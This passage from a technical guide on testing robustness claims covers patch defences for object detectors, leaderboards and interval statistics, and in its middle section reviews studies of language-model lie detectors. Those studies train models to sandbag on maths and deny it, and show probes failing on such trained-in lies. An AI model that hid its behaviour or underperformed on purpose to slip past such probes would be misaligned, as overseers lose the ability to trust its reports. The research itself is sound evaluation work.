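| RetinaNet | 25.8 | 82.8 | 81.3 | 76.4 | 53.5 |
| YOLOv4 | 40.0 | 82.8 | 75.6 | 86.6 | 63.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.4 | 84.0 | 80.1 | 85.8 | 68.9 |
| YOLOv7 | 65.1 | 63.7 | 76.0 | 77.7 | 56.5 |
| Mean over all 11 | 30.7 | 76.5 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 56.2 |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard are almost tied on average across the 11 object detectors, but NAPGuard is best on five, NutNet on four and PAD on two. A defence with a high average can still do harm on a particular detector. NutNet has the highest average and raises DDETR's AP by 62 points, but it lowers YOLOv7's AP by 1.5 points compared with no defence. DIFFender lowers YOLOv7's AP by 8.6 points.

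Patches do less harm to YOLOv7, so a defence has less room to improve its results. That can't be the whole explanation, since NAPGuard still adds 12.6 points there. A defence that alters an image can also damage parts the detector needs, and this damage may outweigh the benefit when the patch was doing little harm. Zheng and colleagues did not test this explanation for YOLOv7. They also used patches made for each detector, so both the patches and the detector change between rows of the table.

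The wider comparison changed several other conclusions:

- Some papers had judged defences by how accurately they locate patches. NAPGuard was by far the best at this and NutNet only average, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. The accuracy of locating patches is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether the object detector still finds people.
- Researchers had blamed the difficulty of natural-looking patches on their fine detail. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between these patches and others, and suggest that the defences fail because such patches are unlike the ones they were designed or trained to recognise.
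- PAD was among the best on digital images, but many defences beat it in 540 photographed frames of printed patches, because it tended to remove people as well. It also took about 32 seconds per image, compared with 0.07 for NutNet.
- The certified defences reached an AP of about 69 on YOLOv3 with a single patch, while NutNet and NAPGuard reached about 87. These scores don't measure the value of the guarantee, which covers every attack within its limits.

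Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their more varied patches, then tested them on two types of patch absent from the training data. On one type, the AP with the SAC defence rose from 4.2 to 71.3, but with the Adyolo defence it rose only from 18.3 to 22.4. More varied training can therefore make a defence much less dependent on the patch, but not in every case.

As with image classifiers, most defences were much weaker against adaptive attacks. PAD held up well, whereas SAC was easy to defeat.

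### Lie detectors on other models and other lies

By the usual definition, a language model lies when it states something it believes to be false. Many lie detectors are probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input. Researchers usually train a probe on examples in which they have instructed the model to be honest or to lie, and hope that the probe will also recognise lies the model was not instructed to tell.

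In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared such prompted lies with lies that come from training. They trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to have a hidden behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly on mathematics questions in English, and to deny it. They kept only answers for which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth, because a model that believes a false statement isn't lying when it repeats it. Their survey of seven existing families of models trained to deceive found little evidence that these models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

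The table compares three detectors on prompted and trained-in lies. The Apollo probe uses activations from the answer. The Did-You-Lie probe uses activations from the model's reply when it is asked whether it has just lied. The third detector uses the pattern of probabilities in the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after the answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

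| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained-in | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three detectors do much worse on trained-in lies, but part of the Apollo probe's loss comes from its threshold. Its AUROC of 0.75 means that its scores still partly separate lies from honest responses, but the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set on ordinary conversations, no longer falls between the two groups. A new threshold might recover some of the loss if enough verified lies of the new kind were available to set it.

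A fourth detector, a separate language model that reads the reasoning and the answer, scored 0.82 on trained-in lies. The comparison favours this detector because Cooney and colleagues had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

Trained-in lies differ from the prompted ones in both how the model came to lie and what it lies about. To separate these, Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to reproduce the behaviour of a model trained to hide its belief about the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector still scored close to chance, so the change in what the model lied about was enough to make them fail. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused the drop in its score.

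On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71 across 31 models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Cooney and colleagues retrained the probes and the question-based classifier for every model, including each of the 13 trained to lie. The results therefore show how well a method of building lie detectors works across models, but not whether a detector built for one model would work on another.

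Cooney and colleagues also reproduced an earlier result for the Apollo probe. Its inventors had reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. After Cooney's team corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, it caught 73.2%.

### What lie detectors learn from their training examples

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined why probes fail on new kinds of falsehood. They had three language models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 true and false answers. They count a role-played falsehood as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This is a broader definition than the usual one, and someone who considers role-play honest could reject the labels.

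In the first version of the test, every false answer follows an instruction to play a character and every true answer follows an instruction to be a helpful assistant. A probe could get a perfect score from the instruction alone. In the second version, both answers follow the same character instruction, so a probe can only use the answer to tell which is true. The table gives the AUROC of four probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

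| Probe | Different instructions | Same instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The first three look about equally good in the first version. With the same instruction, two of them fall below 0.5, meaning they tend to rate the false answer as more truthful. The Did-You-Lie probe kept the most signal of the probes on trained-in lies, but it is the worst of these four here. So the ranking of lie detectors on one kind of lie can be a poor guide to their ranking on another.

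One cause seems to be that a probe may learn to recognise compliance instead of truth, because the honest answers in a typical training set also follow the model's usual instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with questions where the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5. The exception scored 0.956 but gave reversed results on other tests.

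The new probe's training set includes questions that the model is told to answer incorrectly, so truth and obedience no longer go together. It scored perfectly on the formatting test, as expected, since its developers designed the training data to address that problem. Its result on the characters is more convincing because it had not trained on role-play. But other misleading cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on three tests for known cues, including the formatting one, but only 0.171 on characters with the same instruction.

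Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, asked whether one well-chosen probe could detect many kinds of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the facts in the training examples, the layer and the words from which they took activations. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other factor explained more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

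Natarajan and colleagues then tested probes on ten datasets of deceptive answers. The standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. When they picked the best of their specialised probes for each dataset, the mean rose to 0.797. That figure overestimates performance in use, because they picked the probes by their results on the same datasets. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers within one dataset, and the difficulty is finding a rule that also works on the others.

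The gains from specialised probes were uneven. In a game where the model was explicitly told to lie, the best specialised probe raised the AUROC only from 0.984 to 0.985. On questions that pressured the model to deny facts it knew, a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. Training a probe for the kind of deception that matters most can therefore help a lot, but detecting other kinds requires other probes.

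### Choosing a panel of detectors and models

In all three cases, the result depends on a match between the detector and something else, but for different reasons. An OOD detector relies on a pattern in the features, which a new training recipe can remove. A patch defence changes the image that an object detector receives, and object detectors differ in how much a patch harms them and probably also in how well they work on the repaired image. A lie detector can learn a cue that accompanies lies in its training examples but not elsewhere. A good panel therefore varies whatever is most likely to break the match.

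| Case | A reasonable minimum panel |
|---|---|
| OOD detectors | An output-layer, a feature-distance and a clipping detector, each on a network with ordinary training, one with heavy regularisation and one of another architecture, with near and far images |
| Patch defences | Four object detectors: a single-stage one, a two-stage one, a transformer and one that patches barely harm, with both natural-looking and other patches |
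| Lie detectors | Two types of detector on two families of language model, with prompted and trained-in lies, and with true and false answers after the same instruction |

Even these small panels would have exposed the largest failures described here. Two networks and two detectors are enough to show ReAct's gain changing from +13.9 to −11.0 points, if one network was trained with a recipe like TorchVision 2. Adding ten networks trained with mild augmentation might not have revealed this reversal. For NutNet, testing on YOLOv7 matters more than testing on several object detectors that are badly harmed by patches.

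The choice of networks and detectors also depends on what the claim is about. A claim about a new OOD detector needs tests on many networks, with a few established detectors for comparison. A claim about a training method, such as the one used for the team's defended network, needs tests with several detectors on both the defended network and the baseline. With three detectors and two categories of unfamiliar images, the team could measure six gains from the two networks it has already trained. If only the clipping detector shows a gain, the defence may merely have changed the size of the activations.

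Adding post-hoc detectors to a test takes little extra work, since they use the same trained networks. Training more networks takes longer, but a team testing a new OOD detector can often download them, as Krumpl and colleagues did with their 56. Verified lies are harder to obtain than either detectors or networks. A test of several lie detectors should start with the labels, because adding more models doesn't help if nobody knows whether they were lying.

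## Choosing a benchmark suite and reading its results

A benchmark suite provides a ready-made panel of datasets, attacks and detectors, which would otherwise take time to assemble. It fixes the test data, the attack or other stress, the budget and the scoring code. If the team runs its baseline and its defended ResNet-18 through the same suite, the 2-point gain cannot come from differences in the attack library, budget or subset of test images.

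A gain may still come from differences in training, because most suites don't control how models are trained. Two entries on a leaderboard usually differ in architecture, training data and length of training as well as in method. A suite also can't test whether a gain depends on anything it holds constant, so the conditions it fixes have to match those in the claim.

### A leaderboard for adversarial attacks

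*RobustBench* ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, using AutoAttack as the standard evaluation. A new entry needs a public paper and weights that the organisers can attack themselves. Authors who don't share their weights can submit their own AutoAttack result, but the organisers mark it as unverified and may remove it later.

The organisers exclude classifiers that have mostly zero gradients, contain random components, or solve an optimisation problem for each image. No standard attack is reliable against these defences, and the organisers preferred accurate scores to wider coverage. A randomised defence's absence from the leaderboard is therefore not evidence of whether it works.

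The table gives the highest scores in a version from about 2025, according to *RobustBench*'s own model list.

| Dataset | Stress | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | Corruptions | 96.56% | 92.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | Corruptions | 79.93% | 71.08% |
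| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet | Corruptions | 81.38% | 67.55% |

Each adversarial leaderboard uses one type of perturbation limit and one budget, so it can't show whether a model would keep its lead under a different limit or budget. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten of the CIFAR-10 networks under several budgets and three types of limit, and argues that this exposes worst-case failures that a single limit hides. Each leaderboard entry is also a single trained model, so its score can't support a claim about the method without retraining.

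### How outside attacks change the scores

AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. The organisers added the warning because of Xiao's network, which scored 18.50% under AutoAttack. When they ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, the score fell to 7.40%.

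Anyone can submit a stronger evaluation to *RobustBench*, which lists both the AutoAttack score and the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved. A stronger attack can therefore undo a gain. MeanSparse, a modification added to a trained network to make it more robust, appeared to raise one large CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%. The model list now gives 68.94% for the modified network, probably because a stronger attack has since beaten it. The list also includes five other pairs of a network and its MeanSparse version, and the modified network has the lower score in all five.

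Those pairs don't prove that MeanSparse does harm. The attack that lowered the modified networks' scores may never have been run on the original networks, in which case the scores aren't comparable. Measuring the gain would require running the same strong attack on both networks in each pair.

### Reading a gain from a leaderboard

Network size and training data can affect a score more than the method does. One training recipe that uses 100 million generated images appears three times on the CIFAR-10 list, at 58.50% with an 18-layer network, 63.38% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% with a WideResNet-70-16. The two numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth and its width relative to a standard ResNet. Another recipe, on the largest of these networks, scored 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with it. A new defence could therefore rank 30 places above an old one even if its method is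 no better.

Comparing entries with the same architecture and similar data is fairer. On a WideResNet-28-10, for example, the 2023 method decoupled Kullback–Leibler loss scores 0.42 points higher than the recipe of Wang, Pang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and 0.41 points higher on CIFAR-100. The difference is small but consistent across both datasets. The team would learn more by running its own baseline and defended network through the suite's code than by comparing its defence with other groups' entries.

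### Are the attacks too easy to detect?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so strongly that a simple detector catches nearly all of them, and that CIFAR-10 results don't generalise well to higher-resolution images.

They attacked an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 and trained a detector to recognise attacked images by their frequency patterns. They then calculated

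success under detection = attack success rate × share of attacked images that the detector misses

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but a detector that looked only at the images caught all of them. Two older attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, also fooled the network every time, but the detector missed 53% of DeepFool's images and 43% of Carlini–Wagner's.

The result arises because DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner search for the smallest alteration that changes the network's answer, while the PGD-style attacks that AutoAttack runs first are designed to maximise the loss within the budget. Robust accuracy at 8/255 covers every alteration of that size or smaller. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection could stop as soon as the network gave a wrong answer.

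Lorenz and colleagues tried smaller budgets and still found AutoAttack easier to detect than the other attacks. But none of their attacks was designed to evade the detector. A detector is a defence, so it should be tested with an adaptive attack before anyone relies on it. They also didn't test any adversarially trained networks. Fooling these networks usually takes larger alterations, so DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner might lose much of their advantage.

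The objection is partly right, because a robust accuracy of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of attacks would succeed against a system that also screens its inputs. *RobustBench* also concedes that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

### Do CIFAR-10 results carry over?

For the second objection, Lorenz and colleagues compared detection at several image sizes. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, one version of the detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's images, and at 64 × 64 it missed 4%. Judging by its F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms, it also flagged about 34% of unaltered images at the smaller size and 39% at the larger, so part of the improvement came from flagging more images of both kinds. Another version had fewer misses and fewer false alarms at the larger size.

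Even a clear trend in detection wouldn't show whether a defence that works on CIFAR-10 fails on larger images. The leaderboards give more direct evidence. Seven methods appear on both the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lists with an ℓ∞ limit, and ranked by best score, they fall in the same order on both, except for two swaps between neighbours. The comparison is rough because the networks and budgets differ, and because the seven methods span 30 points on CIFAR-10, which makes a similar order more likely.

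CIFAR-100 allows a closer comparison, though its images have no higher resolution than CIFAR-10's. Ten methods have matching WideResNet-34-10 entries on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists, at the same budget. The table names them by lead author.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Rank, CIFAR-10 | Rank, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag (2021) | 60.27% | 31.15% | 1 | 3 |
| Addepalli (2021) | 58.04% | 30.35% | 2 | 7 |
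| Addepalli (2022) | 57.81% | 31.85% | 3 | 2 |
| Chen (2024) | 57.30% | 31.13% | 4 | 4 |
| Cui (2023) | 57.09% | 31.91% | 5 | 1 |
| Chen (2021) | 56.94% | 30.59% | 6 | 6 |
| Jia (2022) | 56.26% | 30.77% | 7 | 5 |
| Wu (2020), the AWP method | 56.17% | 28.86% | 8 | 8 |
| Chen (2020) | 51.12% | 26.94% | 9 | 9 |
| Sitawarin (2020) | 50.72% | 24.57% | 10 | 10 |

The bottom three hold the same places in both rankings. The top seven are within about 4 points of each other on CIFAR-10, and their order in one ranking is almost unrelated to their order in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.11. The objection is therefore fair for small differences in robustness, such as a 2-point gain, but too strong for large ones.

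### A suite for OOD detectors

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares nearly 40 OOD detection methods. Its suite has four standard benchmarks, each pairing one set of familiar images with several sets of unfamiliar ones.

| Familiar images | Near sets | Far sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four |
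| ImageNet-200 (200 of ImageNet's classes) | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K (the usual 1,000 classes) | SSB-hard, NINCO | The same three |

No method was best on all the datasets. This fits the finding that a detector's success depends heavily on how well it suits the network. The suite fixes the images but accepts any pre-trained ImageNet network, so a ranking from one network can't show how the detectors would do on another.

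Zhang and colleagues also removed a serious data leak. Some methods train on example unfamiliar images, and in the first version of the suite those images had categories in common with the test images, so a method could learn the "unfamiliar" classes directly, as in ordinary classification. In version 1.5 the categories don't overlap. That version also provides separate validation images for choosing settings, which many earlier papers had done with the test images.

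Zhang and colleagues divided the sets in the ImageNet benchmarks into near and far by how badly existing detectors did on them, because it is hard to say which images resemble 1,000 varied classes. "Near" therefore has a different meaning here than in the CIFAR benchmarks. A new detector with different weaknesses might do worse on a far set than on a near one.

Two further benchmarks in the suite test what Zhang and colleagues call full-spectrum detection. These benchmarks add blurred, restyled or newly collected pictures of familiar classes, which a detector should accept. All current approaches performed much worse on them. A detector that flags any unusual-looking image can do well on the standard benchmarks, but it would wrongly reject a blurry photograph of a familiar class, such as a dog.

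### When the test images are wrong

Some of the error that a suite measures can come from its own data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 supposedly unfamiliar images actually show objects from ImageNet's classes. A detector correctly accepts 95 of these and wrongly accepts 90 of the other 900. Its true false-positive rate is 10%, but the benchmark reports 18.5%. If the detector improved to accept all 100 and still accepted 90 of the others, the reported rate would rise to 19%.

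Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, measured this effect on 11 popular sets of unfamiliar images, five of which OpenOOD also uses as sources. They compared the full sets with small samples cleaned by the NINCO team, who had drawn 400 images from each set and removed by hand every one that showed an ImageNet object, leaving 2,715 of the 4,400. The average FPR95 was 22.6% on the full sets and 12.2% on the cleaned samples.

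These averages are for one network, EVA02-L, with the best of 21 detectors chosen separately for each full set and each cleaned sample, so they don't show what a user with one fixed detector would get. The cleaned samples have only 151 to 383 images, and picking the best of 21 results on such a small sample makes the error look somewhat too low. This bias can't explain the largest changes, such as the fall in FPR95 from 40.2% to 15.1% on Species, a set of animals, plants and fungi.

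Cleaning also changed how the datasets and detectors ranked. Species looked harder than SSB-hard on the full sets (40.2% against 33.1%) but was easier on the cleaned samples (15.1% against 24.0%). The best detector changed for seven of the 11 sets, though with so few images, some of those changes may be due to chance.

Rozumnyi and colleagues then used labelling errors to build a new test. Earlier annotators had rechecked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Two people reviewed each of these images, and a third helped settle disagreements. The reviewers concluded that 655 clearly show something outside ImageNet's classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that had been labelled "electric ray". The best of the eight supervised networks had an FPR95 of 64.4%. People had already mistaken these images for ImageNet classes, so the figure describes performance on very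 hard cases, not the error rate to expect in normal use.

FPR95 also means different things in these two suites. Rozumnyi and colleagues treat familiar images as the positives, while *OpenOOD v1.5* uses unfamiliar ones. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, FPR95 is therefore the share of familiar images wrongly flagged as unfamiliar when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar images. The two figures aren't comparable, even for the same detector and images.

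### Average-case instead of worst-case robustness

Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, instead measure how often random alterations fool a network. For an image x with label y, the probabilistic robustness is

PR(x, γ) = probability that f(x + δ) = y, when δ is random noise of size at most γ

The suite covers 229 networks, spanning 13 training methods, seven datasets and ten architectures. The table shows five methods with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AT-PR is a form of adversarial training designed for average-case robustness, and CLP penalises a network for giving different outputs on clean and attacked images. A radius of 0.03 is close to 8/255, and 0.12 is about four times as large.

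| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | PR, radius 0.03 | PR, radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With random uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |
| CLP | 81.47% | 49.05% | 99.53% | 94.54% |

The last three methods rank in opposite orders under AutoAttack and under noise. CLP beats AT-PR by 5.0 points under AutoAttack but trails it by 0.9 points at the larger noise radius. The contrast is clearest with ordinary training, where an attacker can fool the network on every image but random noise of about the same size rarely fools it.

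The PR columns count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, so they measure how stable its correct answers are but don't reflect any loss of clean accuracy. Multiplying PR by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that a network classifies correctly both without noise and, on average, with it. At radius 0.03, this share is 92.6% for ordinary training and 83.5% for PGD training, the reverse of their ranking by PR alone. At radius 0.12, PGD training is far ahead on both measures, and its share of all images is 79.5%, against 44.6% for ordinary training.

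Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually gives better average-case robustness than methods designed for that purpose, and suggest that those methods may have little practical use. Their data support this when robustness is measured by whether correct answers stay correct. Someone who expects only mild noise and cares about the total number of errors would still do better with ordinary training or noise training.

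### How averages hide reversals

Adversarial training improves average accuracy across the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of damaged CIFAR-10 images. Under the heaviest fog, however, *RobustBench* reports 74.4% accuracy for an ordinary network and 22.0% to 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. A team choosing a network for a camera on foggy roads would pick the wrong one if it looked only at the average.

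An average over datasets can be just as misleading. Some OOD detectors compare an image with the names of the familiar classes and with a list of other names, and flag it if it matches the other names too well. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried one list taken from a general dictionary and another of close relatives of each familiar class, named by a language model. Over 13 earlier test sets, the dictionary list had a lower average FPR95 (47.2% against 58.3%). On the new set of 655 images, it did worse (74.6% against 58.6%). Which list is better depends on whether the unfamiliar images are distant from the familiar classes or close to them.

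Combining different measures into one score adds another problem, because removing one method can reorder the others. *PRBench* has a composite score that rescales each measure so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds them up. In the CIFAR-10 results, training takes from 3 seconds per pass to 160 for AT-PR, the slowest method. On this scale, the difference between 3 and 36 seconds is worth 0.21. Without AT-PR, the slowest method takes 61 seconds and the same difference is worth 0.57.

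### Tuning, shared sources and pre-training

Researchers who develop methods against a fixed suite may overfit to it. In 2022, the organisers of *RobustBench* added a second set of corrupted images to the ImageNet leaderboard, partly because existing networks may have overfitted to the first set, ImageNet-C. The new corruptions are more realistic and are based on each scene's three-dimensional layout. The leaderboard still ranks entries by their ImageNet-C scores, so a reader has to look up the newer results separately. Small details of the code can also affect the ranking. The top two places changed when the organisers removed an unnecessary resizing step.

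A benchmark suite may contain fewer independent tests than its total suggests. OpenOOD's four standard benchmarks contain 22 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar images, but only 11 different sources of unfamiliar images. Textures appears in all four benchmarks, so a detector that happens to suit it gains four times. The validation images for OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark also come from the same collection as OpenImage-O, one of the far test sets, so tuning may favour that set even though the categories differ.

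Pre-training can expose a network to the categories that a benchmark treats as unfamiliar. SSB-hard takes its categories from ImageNet-21K, which has many more classes than the usual 1,000. Five of the eight supervised networks that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested had trained on ImageNet-21K labels. Each network's best FPR95 on SSB-hard was between 33.1% and 49.9%, compared with 73.1% for a ResNet-50 trained only on the 1,000 classes. Earlier exposure may explain part of this gap, but these networks are also larger and more accurate. DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, scored 48.5%, so a network can do about as well without training on those labels. A cleaner test would be to pre-train the same network with and without the categories in SSB-hard.

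### Questions to ask of any leaderboard

1. Does the suite's stress match the claim? A worst-case score can't establish that a network handles random noise well, and a noise score can't establish that it resists an attacker.
2. What does the score count? Check which class is the positive one, and whether images that the network misclassified from the start are included.
3. What else differs between the two entries? Look for a pair with the same architecture, training data and pre-training. If there is none, run the baseline.
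4. Did both entries face the same attacks? If outsiders have lowered only one of the scores, run their attack on the other network too.
5. Where does the method lose? Ask for results by dataset, corruption and class, and count the conditions in which the baseline does better.
6. Who chose the settings, and on which images? If the authors used the test set, ask for a result on a newer one.
7. Has anyone checked the labels by hand? For a small gain, inspect the images on which the two methods disagree, since label errors there can decide which one wins.
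8. Which methods do the entry rules exclude? The top entry is the best of those that qualified and that somebody submitted.

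## Deciding how many settings are enough and analysing the results

A panel or benchmark suite produces a table of gains, but a longer table isn't always stronger evidence. How much the team can infer about untested settings depends on what it allowed to vary and why.

### The role of each factor

Matteucci, Arzamasov and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability of Experimental Studies*, sort the conditions of an experiment into four roles. The table applies them to the team's study.

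| Role | What the experimenter does | In the team's study |
|---|---|---|
| Held constant | Fixes one level and makes no claim about the others | The attack (AutoAttack) |
| Varied by design | Compares a few chosen levels and reports each one separately | The type of perturbation limit (ℓ∞ or ℓ2) |
| Averaged out | Repeats the run and keeps only the average | The random seed |
| Generalised over | Samples some levels in order to draw conclusions about untested ones | The architecture and the dataset |

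A factor's role in a study depends on the study's claim. Someone who wants the best classifier for a single dataset can hold the dataset constant, but a team that wants to draw conclusions about image classifiers in general has to vary it. A common mistake is to hold a factor constant in the experiment and then generalise over it in the paper's abstract.

The team first averages the differences across seeds within each setting. With five seeds for each method in each of eight settings, this reduces 40 measured differences to eight gains. Treating the 40 as independent results would make the standard error about half as large as it should be.

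Researchers often leave the population of settings unstated. In *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues describe each behavioural experiment as one sample from a universe of possible experiments that nobody has written down. Their example is a century of research on whether groups outperform individuals working alone. The findings conflict, and they are hard to combine because each study used its own tasks, incentives and time limits. Robustness results are similarly hard to combine when each paper chooses its own recipe and budget.

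### Eight settings and two intervals

In an invented example, the team tests its defence in eight new settings that share no architecture or dataset. The team leaves out ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 because it developed the defence there, so the gain is probably larger than usual. The eight gains, in percentage points, are 2.0, 1.4, 0.3, −0.6, 1.1, 2.5, −0.2 and 0.7.

1. The gains add up to 7.2, so the mean is 7.2/8 = 0.9.
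2. The squared distances from the mean add up to 7.92. Dividing by 7 (one less than the number of settings) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.06.
3. The standard error of the mean is 1.06/√8 ≈ 0.38.
4. For eight values, the multiplier from the t distribution is 2.365. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is 0.9 ± 0.89, or 0.01 to 1.79.
5. For one new setting, the standard deviation is multiplied by √(1 + 1/8), which gives 1.13. The 95% prediction interval is 0.9 ± 2.67, or about −1.8 to 3.6.

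The confidence interval estimates the average gain across all the settings that the eight represent, which is what someone choosing a default defence for many future projects needs to know. It lies just above zero, so the defence probably helps on average. The prediction interval is more relevant to someone with one new network, because it gives a range for the gain in a single further setting. That range runs from clear harm to a larger benefit than any the team has seen.

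The square root in the last step shows why the prediction interval is so much wider. The 1 stands for how far the new setting may lie from the average, and the 1/8 for the uncertainty about the average itself. Testing more settings shrinks only the 1/8. If the standard deviation stayed at 1.06, the half-widths of the two intervals would be:

| Number of settings | Average gain | Gain in one new setting |
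|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±2.6 | ±5.3 |
| 5 | ±1.3 | ±3.2 |
| 8 | ±0.9 | ±2.7 |
| 20 | ±0.5 | ±2.3 |
| 50 | ±0.3 | ±2.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±2.1 |

The number of settings needed therefore depends on the purpose. Here, three are nearly useless both for estimating the average gain and for predicting the gain in a new setting. The team needs about 20 to estimate the average gain to within half a point. Beyond that, more settings barely improve the prediction for a new one, because most of the remaining uncertainty is real variation in how well the defence works from one setting to another.

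Adding seeds helps even less. The variance of the eight gains is 1.06² ≈ 1.13. If seed noise in every setting is the same as on the ResNet-18, where five seeds per method gave a standard error of 0.28 points, it contributes only 0.28² ≈ 0.08 of that variance. The other 1.05 comes from differences between settings. Even with unlimited seeds, the prediction interval would run from −1.7 to 3.5 points, compared with −1.8 to 3.6 now.

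The same numbers show how to spend a fixed budget. With K settings and n seeds per method in each,

standard error of the mean gain = √(1.05/K + 0.40/(K × n))

where 0.40 is the variance of the difference between two single runs. Forty pairs of runs give a standard error of 0.38 as eight settings with five seeds, 0.25 as 20 settings with two, and 0.19 as 40 settings with one. Each new setting also needs its own tuning, so the last design costs far more than the first. With one seed per setting, the team also couldn't separate seed noise from real variation. Two or three seeds in as many settings as it can afford to tune is a reasonable compromise.

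### How often the defence would do harm

Medical researchers face the same question when they combine trials of one treatment in different hospitals. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, recommend reporting the expected share of comparable studies in which a treatment would help or harm by a meaningful amount. They calculate it from the t distribution behind the prediction interval, which is

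mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies and SE is the standard error of the mean.

In one example from Siemens and colleagues, 22 studies measured how exercise-based rehabilitation affects the quality of life of people with heart failure, on a scale of 0 to 105. The average improvement was 7.4 points, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 10.3. The prediction interval ran from an improvement of 20 points to a worsening of 5. Counting changes of at least 5 points as meaningful, they expect a benefit in about 65% of comparable studies and harm in about 3%.

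The same calculation for the team's eight gains gives a 23% chance that the defence lowers robust accuracy in a new setting, and an 18% chance that the defence raises it by at least 2 points, as it did in the first test. These two figures are probably more useful to a reader than either interval.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the eight settings are a random sample from the population the claim is about, and that gains in that population are roughly normally distributed. Eight values are too few for the team to check the second assumption well.

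It can't estimate the spread well either. A 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 2.2 points, so the true range of gains could be much narrower or wider than the prediction interval suggests. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, explain that a 95% prediction interval covers 95% of true effects only on average over many analyses. They simulated analyses like a published one of seven drug trials. With several common methods, half of the intervals covered at least 98% of the true effects, but for most methods the average coverage was only 80% to 90% because some intervals were far too narrow. A reader can't tell from a single published interval whether it covers nearly all of the true effects or far too few.

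The shape of the distribution seems to matter less. When Mátrai and colleagues simulated skewed or two-peaked effects, average coverage hardly changed. Two peaks would still matter to the team. If the defence gained about 2 points on convolutional networks and nothing on transformers, separate results for each family would be much more useful than one wide interval.

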